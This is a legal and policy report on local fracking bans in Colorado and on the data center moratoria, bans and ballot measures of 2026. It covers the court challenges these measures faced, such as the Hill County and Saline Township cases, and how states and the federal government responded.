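The Colorado Supreme Court found that Longmont's fracking ban conflicted with state law. Colorado had detailed rules on fracking, from the disclosure of chemicals to the location of waste pits, and a statute meant to let each oil and gas pool produce at its "maximum efficient rate". The ban applied even to companies that obeyed every state rule. The court said this made the rules pointless within the city and that the ban "materially impedes" the state's interest in oil and gas development. It had reached a similar conclusion in 1992, when it struck down Greeley's ban on all drilling.

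The argument about copying is the weakest part of this reasoning, because whether other cities might agree with Longmont has little to do with whether its own ban harmed anyone outside the city. The argument about shared pools is stronger, because a neighbor who owns part of the same pool can lose money from a vote he had no say in.

In November 2013, voters in Fort Collins, farther north, approved a milder measure, a five-year moratorium that would let the city study fracking's effects on health and property values. The city argued that this was a "time-out", but the court disagreed in its companion ruling, *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016). It reasoned that a freeze disrupted the status quo instead of preserving it, because companies frack virtually all Colorado wells. It also found five years "different in kind" from a short pause, such as the ten-month halt on casino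 development that a lower Colorado court had considered in 1995. The judges expressly left open whether a much shorter fracking moratorium would be lawful.

Neither Colorado ruling establishes how much drilling the measures had stopped. Residents' groups argued that the Longmont case required a trial on whether the ban had halted production, but the court held that the answer made no difference. It compared the texts of the city and state rules and did not examine their effects. Fort Collins exempted existing wells whose operators had agreed to limit methane leaks, so at least some production could continue there. According to the Federalist Society's *Colorado Supreme Court Strikes Down Local Fracking Bans* (2016), the rulings were likely to have little short-term effect because oil prices were low. Longmont's council rules also still kept most new drilling away from homes.

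Most places that voted for fracking restrictions did not depend on drilling. The Washington Times (2016) described the half-dozen Colorado communities that did so as mainly liberal college towns with little or no connection to the energy industry. Most counties that banned genetically modified crops also had little connection to the industry they restricted. Denton, Texas, which had wells, was closer to an exception.

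### Colorado's 2019 law

In April 2017 gas from a severed line leaked into a house in Firestone, north of Denver, and exploded, killing two men. The next year Colorado's voters rejected a proposal to increase the minimum distance between new wells and buildings statewide. In the same election they gave Democrats control of the state government and elected Polis governor. HuffPost reported that he had campaigned on giving communities more say over fracking.

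The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 19-181* (2019) changed the law under which the cities had lost in court. It replaced "foster" with "regulate" in the state's declared purpose for oil and gas development. Under the bill, leaving oil or gas in the ground no longer counts as waste if the state commission finds it necessary to protect health or the environment. The bill also gave local governments express power to regulate the location of wells and their noise, traffic, dust and other surface effects, and it allowed local rules to be stricter than the state's.

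The law still does not clearly permit a ban. Local governments must regulate "in a reasonable manner", and their protections may go only as far as "necessary and reasonable". The Senate sponsor wanted to let localities be "more protective than the state if they choose", according to remarks quoted in Colorado Lawyer (2019), but admitted that legislators had found "necessary and reasonable" difficult to define.

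Longmont's residents tried and failed to bring back their fracking ban. In December 2019 Judge Nancy Salomone closed the case because she did not consider a change in the statute an "extraordinary circumstance" that would justify reopening it, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado judge closes fracking ban case in Longmont* (2019). A judge ruled against the ban again in November 2020, according to the Daily Camera's *Boulder District Judge rules against reinstating Longmont fracking ban* (2020). In June 2026 the city barred the largest data centers by capping energy consumption, as Bryan reported in *Longmont bans hyperscale data centers amid concerns about energy and water use*.

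#### Who used the new power

Two neighboring counties used the 2019 law in opposite ways. Boulder County adopted a moratorium on new permits that year and later required most new well sites to be at least 2,500 feet from homes and schools, 500 feet more than the state required. Weld County set up its own oil and gas department to process permits faster. A mid-2020 map reproduced in *Colorado's SB 19-181 and the COGCC Rules are First of Their Kinds* (Davis, 2022) shows pending and approved drilling permits across northeastern Colorado, with none in Boulder County.

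The map is poor evidence that Boulder's rules stopped drilling. Weld produced 87 percent of the state's crude oil. In 2018, before the law existed, oil and gas royalties came to $10.3 million in Weld and $224,000 in Boulder, so Boulder had far less to lose by being strict. Davis worries that growth in counties like Weld, which have no incentive to tighten their rules, could cancel out the gains in counties like Boulder.

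Drilling has continued in the suburbs of Denver too. In April 2026 state regulators approved an SM Energy project in Aurora, the state's third-largest city, about 3,000 feet from a reservoir. A residents' group had raised enough money to hire lawyers and formally take part in the case (Plautz 2026, *Colorado regulators approve drilling project in test for fracking law*). By August Crestone Peak had clearance for a 108-well pad on state land near the same reservoir, and federal officials were preparing to auction drilling rights nearby (Jaffe 2026, *BLM will offer parcels near Aurora Reservoir for oil and gas drilling*). The 2019 law gave opponents a better hearing, but the state commission could still approve the wells.

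Horizontal drilling weakens local control further, because a company can put its equipment in one place and extract gas from under another. In June 2026 the town of Erie, which straddles Boulder and Weld counties, reversed an earlier decision and agreed to sell about 182 acres of its underground mineral rights to SM Energy. The company will drill horizontal wells beneath homes there (Franz 2026, *Erie reverses course and approves contentious deal to sell mineral rights*).

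Mineral owners who refuse to sell may not be able to stop a company from extracting their gas. Under Colorado's "forced pooling" rules, a company can ask the state to include all the minerals in a drilling area if it owns, or has the owners' consent for, more than 45 percent of them. The unwilling owners receive a share of the proceeds. The company may be able to drill under their land, but it cannot use the surface without their permission. The 2019 law made this harder for companies, since previously any interested owner could apply.

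### Law, party and money

The wording of the state statutes is a poor guide to how the courts ruled. New York's towns won even though state law expressly displaced local rules on the industry, while Colorado's cities lost under a law with no such clause. The main goals of both statutes were to prevent waste and protect each owner's fair share of a common pool. New York's judges held that a town does not waste gas by refusing to allow drilling, but Colorado's held that a ban on fracking did lead to waste.

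Precedent is a much better predictor. A lawyer who knew New York's mining cases of 1987 and 1996, or Colorado's Greeley case of 1992, could have forecast the result in that state. It also helped the New York towns that the legislature had changed the goal of the state's statute in 1978 from promoting oil and gas development to regulating it. Colorado made the same change in 2019.

Politics better explains whether a local victory or defeat lasted. New York's legislature could have overturned the Dryden decision but did not. Texas's legislature overrode local bans without waiting for a court ruling.

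Party alone does not explain the difference. House Bill 40 had 72 Republican sponsors and seven Democratic ones, but at least 27 Democrats must have voted for it, since Republicans held only 98 of the 150 seats in the Texas House. In Colorado, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in 2013 and 2014 but did not pass a law like the 2019 one, and a state agency under a Democratic governor was opposing Longmont in court. By 2019 the party had changed its position. LegiScan's *CO SB181* (2019) lists a final Senate vote of 19 to 16 that April, and all four of the bill's main sponsors were Democrats.

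The industry's size fits the outcomes in Texas and New York more closely. Texas is the country's largest oil and gas producer, and TIPRO (2015), an association of the state's independent producers, ranked House Bill 40 as the most significant of the nearly 400 bills it had tracked that session. New York had never allowed high-volume shale drilling, so companies there held leases, but legislators had few jobs or royalty payments to protect.

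Colorado only partly fits this pattern. It had more than 52,000 active wells in 2014, and its oil production rose by 40 percent in the years after 2016, yet the legislature gave local governments more power during that boom. The industry's value may explain why the legislature did not give them a clear right to ban fracking. Most of Colorado's oil came from one county, so legislators from elsewhere could vote for local control with little economic harm to their own districts.

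In November 2026, Colorado voters were rejecting a constitutional amendment that would have prevented state and local bans on natural gas appliances. With 86 percent of votes counted, 53.5 percent were opposed, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Colorado voters reject 'right to natural gas' in state constitution* (2026). A conservative group co-founded by Phil Anschutz, who made his first fortune in oil and gas, had promoted the amendment. Its defeat left in place Denver's 2023 restrictions on gas appliances in some new buildings.

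## Data center bans and moratoria in American courts

Unlike a gas well, a data center isn't tied to a particular deposit, so a developer that loses in one town can often try another. Towns also face fewer state laws limiting their power than they did over oil and gas. Bommarito found that, as of April 2026, West Virginia was the only state that had stripped its localities of power over data centers. Lawsuits so far have mostly concerned older limits on local power, such as whether a county may pause construction at all and whether a town may refuse an industry outright.

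### What towns object to

The largest data centers use a lot of power, water and land but employ few people. Bommarito describes single buildings of 250,000 square feet or more with 50 to 150 permanent workers. Cooling equipment and backup generators can produce 75 to 85 decibels of noise outdoors around the clock, and cooling a large facility can take 300,000 to 500,000 gallons of water a day. Supporters point to construction jobs, investment and property taxes (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

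About half of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed cite environmental harm, and about half cite strain on the power supply. Water appears in 43 percent, costs to the public or the local economy in 39 percent, and noise in 26 percent. Property values, a common issue in zoning disputes, appear in only 7 percent. Some residents also expect to pay for new power lines and plants through their electricity bills. In Virginia, Dominion Energy asked for a rate increase of about 15 percent, partly because of growing demand from data centers.

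Artificial intelligence is nearly absent from the stated reasons. A fifth of the texts mention AI computing, but Bommarito reports this as part of what the pauses cover, and none of his 12 categories of concern is about what the computers do. Many opponents may still dislike AI, but leaving it out is sensible legal drafting because noise and water clearly fall within the police power. Oakland lost its nuclear-free ordinance largely because a judge decided that the city was trying to change national policy, and a town that banned data centers to slow AI would invite a similar argument.

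### How many places have acted

Of the 222 measures in Bommarito's April 2026 survey, about 207 cover data centers, sometimes together with cryptocurrency mining or battery storage. That count includes some measures that were only proposed or pending, and a few by states, so fewer than 207 local data center pauses were in force that month. The measures have become more frequent. Among those with a recorded date, 59 were from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026.

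Ohio (35), Michigan (34) and Georgia (24) accounted for 42 percent of the measures. In each state, the pauses followed specific proposals for very large projects. In Monroe County, Georgia, nearly 900 residents came to one hearing.

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers. Bommarito had already found measures in 30 states, so Aton's finding gives little indication of how many more places acted over the summer. Aton adds that most of the measures were pauses while officials wrote standards, and that companies find it harder to lobby hundreds of local governments than a few statehouses.

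#### The ballot measures

Voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centers by November 13, 2026, and 46 of the results favored limits, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Many of those 46 results were rejections of measures that would have helped a data center. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the 41 measures on the November 3 ballot.

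| Measure | Approved | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | 0 |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | 0 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | 0 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | 0 |
| New zoning rules | 2 | 0 |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | 0 |
| Stricter review of large projects | 0 | 1 |
| Nonbinding statement against data centers | 2 | 0 |
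| Nonbinding statement in favor | 0 | 7 |
| Rezoning or other permission for a data center | 0 | 5 |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 0 | 1 |

Voters therefore approved 27 measures against data centers that day, and 20 of them were bans or pauses. At least two more restrictions had passed earlier in the year. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to give voters a veto over special tax districts worth $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 86 percent to 14 percent to ban data centers, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

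Ohio held 21 of the November votes. Trapnell lists outright bans in five Ohio communities, while Bonatesta counts only three full bans. The difference probably comes from bans with narrow exceptions, which Bonatesta treats as partial. Four other Ohio communities banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

Opponents' only loss in November was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review process for large developments by 325 to 105. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result should not be read as a referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The city had already rezoned 320 acres for a data center in 2025, and the measure would not have affected it.

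Opponents lost again on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center project already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The question was split into two measures, which brings the year's total to 49, with 46 results in favor of limits. Two votes remain in December. Hollis, Maine, decides on December 8 whether to pause data centers of 2,500 square feet or more for 180 days, and Mandan, North Dakota, decides on December 15 whether to ban those that use 25 megawatts or more.

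Harwood and Clarksville both had a project well advanced before the vote. Similarly, bans on genetically modified crops did worst in counties that already expected to use them. However, two small towns are weak evidence of a pattern.

The vote totals also overstate how easily opponents can win, because some petitions never reached a ballot. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. The clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Joplin, Missouri, organizers collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed (Ballotpedia).

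### Drafting mistakes that matter in court

Many local governments have written their moratoria in ways that make them hard to defend. As noted earlier, 59 percent of the texts lack definitions, which lets a developer argue that its "server farm" or "colocation center" is not a data center, or that the rule is too vague to enforce. Companies can also avoid definitions based on size. If the threshold is 5,000 square feet, for example, a company can build a 4,999-square-foot facility.

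About 77 percent of the moratorium texts have no exemptions, even for companies that already hold permits. This makes claims for compensation easier, because the *Penn Central* test considers, among other factors, what the owner reasonably expected when investing. A developer that bought land and won approvals under the old rules has a much better claim than one that only had plans. A quarter of the texts also contain no findings about the problem the pause is meant to solve, and judges look to those findings first when they ask why a council acted.

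These figures probably make the drafting look somewhat worse than it is. Bommarito's sample includes motions and meeting minutes, which often leave out findings, and about a sixth of the texts are unrelated to data centers. The figures also measure legal risk, which matters only if somebody sues.

Long moratoria are also legally vulnerable, because under *Tahoe-Sierra* judges may be skeptical of any that last more than a year. Among moratoria with a stated number of days, the median is 365, so at least half last a year or more. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has since extended it through June 2026.

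The procedure for adopting a moratorium varies by state. Georgia's supreme court held in 2001 that a truly temporary moratorium is not a final legislative act, so Georgia's counties can safely adopt one by resolution. A South Carolina council that adopted one by resolution would risk losing in court.

Chatham County, North Carolina, drafted its moratorium more carefully. The ordinance cites the state's moratorium statute by number. It covers data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining, so a company cannot avoid it by relabeling a project. It ends when the county adopts new zoning rules or on February 11, 2027, whichever comes first. Besides an end date, the statute requires a county to describe the problem, explain why other options would not work, and set out what it will do during the pause. The county must also let projects with building permits go ahead, and it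 cannot extend the pause unless it has taken all reasonable steps to finish that work. Opponents can ask a court for a fast review. The statute limits Chatham, but it also settles in advance whether the county has the power to impose a pause at all, the question that defeated Hill County, Texas.

### Hill County, Texas

Hill County, a rural county southwest of Dallas, had no zoning and did not require building permits. Its top elected official, County Judge Shane Brassell, had confirmed this in a letter to RCM Hill, which planned a 1,235-megawatt data center on more than 800 acres of farmland there. On May 12, 2026, the county's commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers, power generation and large battery projects outside city limits. Hill appears to have been the first Texas county to pass a data center moratorium, according to *Texas county rescinds data center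 moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026).

The commissioners knew the vote might be unlawful. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), Brassell said "it's illegal" and Commissioner Jim Holcomb said it was "against the law", and both then voted for the measure. When one commissioner asked whether a revision could make it legal, the county attorney, David Holmes, answered that they could revise it however they wanted, but he did not believe they had the authority.

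Texas applies Dillon's Rule to its counties, so they have only the powers state law grants them, and no statute lets a county halt construction. The state attorney general's office applied this reasoning to a county's solar moratorium in 2023. Texas cities with home rule are in a much better position to impose a moratorium.

#### The claim for $100 million

RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27 and said the moratorium exposed the county to more than $100 million in damages. RCM Hill had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land, most of which the county had appraised as farmland at $7,100 an acre. It argued that the county had taken its property because the right to buy at that price was worth less than nothing without a data center.

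This was the weaker half of the lawsuit. RCM Hill did not yet own the land and had spent nearly $1 million, about 1% of the sum it named. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a one-year delay would not have counted as a total loss, and the land kept its value as farmland throughout.

The company had an unusual reason to say that even a short pause would hurt it. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was running a one-time study called Batch Zero to allocate power among large new customers. To stay in the study, a developer had to attest by July 10 that it held every discretionary local approval or needed none. RCM Hill had relied on Brassell's letter for this, and it said that the moratorium made the attestation impossible and would delay the project by a year or more. It also said that potential tenants and lenders had stopped talking to it. If so, a county could seriously harm a developer with a pause of only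 a few weeks.

The commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium on June 4, after 23 days, saying they wanted to protect taxpayers. They replaced it with a review process that requires developers to disclose expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and to notify neighbors and local media, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*. The lawsuit continued for some weeks because RCM Hill said it had been harmed the moment the county voted. The company withdrew the suit in July, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. No judge ruled on the moratorium or on the claim for compensation.

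Brassell said the settlement felt like a loss in many ways but the fight had been worth it. He told Lee (2026), in *Texas county lifts data center ban after lawsuit*, that a couple of projects had left and that the county had found others it had not known about. The new disclosure rules might have revealed the same projects at no legal cost. One resident thought the county should have copied a moratorium on green energy projects that Van Zandt County passed in February. That probably would not have helped, because Van Zandt is also a Texas county and different wording would not give a county a power the state has not granted.

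Other places in North Texas have also faced legal challenges from developers when they tried to stop or slow data centers (Arauz Peña, *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, 2026). The law firm K&L Gates told its clients that public resistance was a major risk for data center projects in Texas and nationally (*Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*, 2026).

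### States where nobody can pause

No Virginia county or city appears in Bommarito's inventory, not even Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world. The reason is two court decisions from the 1970s. In 1974, Fairfax County adopted an emergency moratorium that stopped developers from filing site plans and preliminary subdivision plats. The next year, in *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne*, Virginia's supreme court held that the county lacked the power to do this because no state law granted it, expressly or by implication.

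In 1977, the same court ruled out the most obvious way around *Horne*. Greene County had zoned all its land as a single interim district while it worked on a permanent plan with eight districts. The court struck down the interim ordinance as arbitrary because it bore no relation to the plan that followed. A Virginia county therefore cannot freeze applications or use makeshift zoning to get the same result.

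Loudoun publicly accepted that it could not impose a moratorium and changed its permanent zoning instead. Data centers had been allowed "by right" in some districts, so the county had to approve any project that met the written standards. The county removed that right, and developers now need a special exception for each project. The change took more than a year, and developers could rush to file applications in the meantime, which a moratorium is meant to prevent. But the new rule has no end date and rests on ordinary zoning power, which Virginia's counties clearly have.

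Pennsylvania and New Jersey are nearly as strict. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2001 that the state's planning code does not let a township halt development while it revises its zoning. New Jersey forbids moratoria by statute, except for up to six months when a qualified health professional certifies a clear and imminent danger to residents' health. New Jersey also gives landowners a right to be free of illegal moratoria, and in 2022 an appeals court applied that right to a town that had refused sewer capacity without properly following its own rules. A New Jersey township that wants to keep data centers out has to rewrite its zoning, as Loudoun did.

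### Saline Township and the duty to allow

Michigan towns that refuse a data center altogether face a different legal risk. On September 10, 2025, the board of Saline Township, a farming community south of Ann Arbor, refused to rezone 575 acres for a $7 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued within days. They argued that the refusal was exclusionary zoning, the unreasonable exclusion of a legitimate land use, and that it violated Michigan's constitution.

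The township's board voted to settle on October 1, and on October 15 the court entered a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, that allowed the project to go ahead. The board's refusal had lasted five weeks, and no judge had ruled on whether it was lawful.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, tried to join the case to undo the settlement. She argued that the board had voted in private and had agreed to a form of conditional zoning that its own ordinance did not allow. In February 2026 Judge Julia Owdziej denied her request because the case was closed and Haushalter had waited months too long. A video also showed that the board had voted in public, although a clerical error in the minutes suggested otherwise. By then the developers had paid the utility DTE Energy a nonrefundable $40 million and ordered $2 billion in equipment, their lawyer told the court, according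 to Planet Detroit. The sponsors of Oakland's nuclear ordinance also lost their appeal over timing. In both cases a local government stopped defending its decision, and residents who wanted to defend it tried to step in too late.

Haushalter and other residents filed a separate complaint in January, arguing that the township had skipped a required hearing and failed to publish a notice. Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the project was under development and the board had approved a property tax break for it. A resident and her attorney were asking the State Tax Commission to intervene, saying the township had skipped crucial steps.

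The cost of litigation probably influenced the settlement more than Michigan law did. A township can lawfully refuse a rezoning, and the developer would have had to show that the refusal was unreasonable. But a small township would have had to pay to defend its decision against a company with $7 billion at stake.

#### Gibraltar's one-year pause

A second Michigan lawsuit could produce the ruling that the Saline case did not. In August 2026, the developer of a proposed 100-megawatt data center at the former McLouth Steel site in Gibraltar sued the city, alleging that it had unlawfully imposed a one-year moratorium (CBS News, *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*, 2026; Allnutt, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, 2026).

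As a city with home rule, Gibraltar has one advantage over Saline Township. But Michigan has no statute that authorizes moratoria, and no appeals court there has upheld one longer than six months. The developer might also argue that the city singled out its project. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims since 2000, when it held that a single owner can sue if a government treats it differently from others in the same position for no rational reason. Cities reduce this risk by applying a moratorium to every data center and exempting projects that already have permits.

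### What has held so far

The restrictions that have fared best in court allow data centers but require developers to get permission. Hood County, Texas, won using only its ordinary review process. Two developers sued to enforce what they claimed was the county's automatic approval of their concept plan for two data center projects. On July 21, 2026, Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the case and barred them from bringing it again in the same form, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The ruling lets the county keep reviewing the projects but does not establish that it can refuse them.

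Temporary moratoria have stayed in force where a state statute authorizes them or a city has home rule, but mostly because nobody has obtained a court ruling against them. At least 18 states have some form of statute on moratoria. Ohio has more of these measures than any other state, but no appeals court there has ruled on whether a moratorium is valid. A developer facing a six-month pause may reasonably decide that waiting costs less than suing. Moratoria are most vulnerable to legal challenge when a county relies on a general power it may not have, as Hill County did.

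A moratorium can also end without leaving any rules in place. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had adopted a new zoning district for data centers. Residents who thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak then gathered 700 signatures for a referendum. In March 2026 the council voted 4 to 2 to repeal the ordinance. The mayor said the repeal let the council pass another ordinance immediately, while a referendum would have kept it from acting for five months.

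The permanent bans are too new to judge. The Ohio bans that Trapnell lists are all in cities and villages, which have home rule under the state constitution, so the argument that local governments lack the power to ban data centers is less promising there than it was in Hill County. The bans are more vulnerable to the claim that a town may not completely exclude a lawful industry. New York's highest court rejected a similar objection when it let Dryden ban drilling, but other states' courts do not have to follow that ruling. Bans that apply only above 25 megawatts should be easier to defend, because a smaller data center could still open.

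Monterey Park may face the strongest claim for compensation because its ban stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build. A developer at that stage has spent far more in reliance on the old rules than RCM Hill had in Texas.

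## State and federal responses to data center bans

Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban within months, and many states barred local seed rules before any of their counties had tried one. So far only West Virginia has similarly blocked local rules to protect data centers. Most state action in 2026 instead moved toward restricting them, and the governors of New York and Oregon paused state permits. President Trump strongly supports data centers, but neither his July 2025 order on them nor the permitting law he signed on December 3, 2026, overrides local zoning.

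### West Virginia and South Dakota

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, covers "high impact" data centers, whose computing equipment needs at least 90 megawatts and which start operating on or after July 1, 2025, according to the State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025). The statute, as published by the West Virginia Legislature, forbids counties and cities, including those with home rule, from adopting or enforcing rules that "limit, in any way" the construction, expansion or operation of a certified project. By contrast, Texas's House Bill 40 let cities keep reasonable limits on noise and traffic from oil wells.

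Legislators justified the prohibition by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The law also sends much of the new property tax revenue to the state. In *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities Local Governments and Schools* (2025), the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, a critic of the law, estimated that a hypothetical $2 billion data center in Tucker County would bring the county commission about $4.65 million instead of $6.19 million. Residents could therefore lose the power to refuse a project, along with some of the revenue that might have persuaded them to accept it. Some lawmakers have since moved to restore local control.

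In 2026, South Dakota's legislature considered two bills for a one-year statewide moratorium on large data centers. Opponents objected that a statewide halt would limit local governments' authority. Legislators then passed Senate Bill 135, which prohibits the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

A later South Dakota legislature could repeal that protection. California's legislature, for example, blocked new county bans on genetically modified crops and later allowed them again. The South Dakota law is more useful in court, because the legislature has put in writing that it intends to leave room for local rules. A developer would therefore have difficulty arguing, as companies did in Hawaii, that general state statutes leave no room for them.

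### Statewide pauses

Maine nearly became the first state to halt large data centers. Its legislature passed a bill to freeze approvals until October 2027 for those needing more than 20 megawatts, while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity bills, air and water, according to The Star's *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in April 2026. The bill would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, Fortune (2026) reported. Mills said she would have signed it if it had exempted that project.

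New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, which would have stopped state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which created a narrower pause. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes its main terms:

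- it applies to data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more;
- it pauses discretionary permits from the state's environmental department;
- it exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education;
- it lasts until the state finishes an environmental study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. If the study takes longer than a year, the order could be harder to defend under *Tahoe-Sierra*. The order does not cover projects that need no discretionary environmental permit, because it does not ban construction itself.

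The order leaves New York's towns free to refuse data centers but makes it harder for them to accept large ones. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, objected for that reason and wanted local governments to be able to make their own deals with technology companies.

The same conflict has gone further in Oregon, where Governor Tina Kotek also paused data center permits statewide. The small city of Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. In October 2026 five of its six council members voted to declare a state of emergency over the threat of "widespread financial loss", a ground Oregon law allows. The resolution asks Kotek to reconsider and authorizes the city manager to go to court, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Josephine County's defeat over genetically modified crops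 suggests that home rule would not help Umatilla much against an express state law. The city's better argument is probably that the governor exceeded her powers.

A bill in Georgia would have forbidden counties and cities to issue permits for new data centers until March 2027. States usually preempt local governments to force a technology on unwilling towns, but this bill would have kept new data centers even out of towns that wanted them.

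Pennsylvania has 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data center capacity, more than any other state, and 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Gibbs (2026), *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*. On August 18, 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order restricting data center development after his own proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). In June, the state House passed a bill that would let municipalities pause data center applications while they update their land-use rules, according to MeriTalk. Pennsylvania's supreme court said in 2001 that municipalities did not have this power.

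### Which way most states moved

States competed for data centers until recently, and 38 of them offer tax incentives. Tim Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, reports in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) that 32 percent of the bills he reviewed in the summer of 2025 would have created or increased incentives. Among 473 bills from the 2026 legislative sessions, the share was about 11 percent. Almost 90 percent addressed problems that data centers cause or were at least less favorable to data centers.

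States had enacted 47 of those measures by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut incentives and twelve required studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, both from April 2025. Most of these laws are modest, such as rules that make data centers pay for their own power lines but still allow them to be built.

The November 2026 elections may lead to stronger measures. Incoming governors in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas promised to stop or pause construction, and the winners in New York and Oregon pledged to prolong existing pauses. About 40 percent of the country's pending data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors made such promises, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton 2026). Among Republicans, Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire has proposed a temporary pause in the state's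 2027 budget. Many of these governors will need their legislatures to agree, and a single local project can defeat a statewide halt, as happened in Maine.

The industry therefore has less reason to expect help from state governments than oil or seed companies did. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) contrasts data centers with housing, where state legislators have overridden local zoning because they favor growth more than town councils do. On data centers, state politicians mostly share the voters' hostility. Texas could still be an exception. *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, by making them ineligible under its zoning, and that state senator Paul Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban.

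#### Did the local bans come first?

Local pauses came before statewide ones. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted its pause a year before New York's order. In early 2026, MultiState counted 14 bills for statewide moratoria in 11 states. None had passed either chamber, while dozens of localities had already stopped accepting projects. Data Center Watch found in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that cities and counties had enacted most restrictions before July.

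The order of events does not show that one caused the other, because public opinion was changing at the same time. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites Heatmap polling that found 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Local and state politicians may both have been reacting to that change, as New Zealand's councils and members of parliament were probably reacting to public opinion about nuclear ships. Hochul also faced reelection amid complaints about high utility bills.

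The link between local pauses and state action is strongest where state legislation addresses the pauses themselves. South Dakota's law protects them, Pennsylvania's House bill would authorize them, and Bernard found other bills that guided local governments on how to impose them. Legislators would have had little reason to write such provisions if no towns were trying to stop data centers. In New York's case, local pauses were more likely one of several pressures behind the order. In early August, Aton found governors and legislators elsewhere hesitant to follow Hochul, and their positions hardened mainly during the election campaign.

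### What the federal government has done

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order that speeds up federal environmental reviews and permits for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, cost at least $500 million or protect national security. It also directs the commerce secretary to offer financial support. MultiState notes that the order does not override state permits, zoning or energy regulation, so a county board can still reject a project that meets every federal requirement.

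Attempts to restrain the states went further but were aimed mostly at laws regulating AI systems. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal that Food & Water Watch's *Trump's Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers* describes as blocking local laws on AI and related infrastructure. Supporters later failed to put similar language into the annual defense bill. The vote was a defeat for federal preemption, but the proposal's focus on AI makes it weaker evidence of how senators would vote on preempting local zoning.

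A second order, in December 2025, called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt state data center laws. It also told agencies to look for funds they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", without exempting data center rules. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, pointed out this omission, according to The Regulatory Review. An agency could try to use it to put financial pressure on a state that pauses data center construction.

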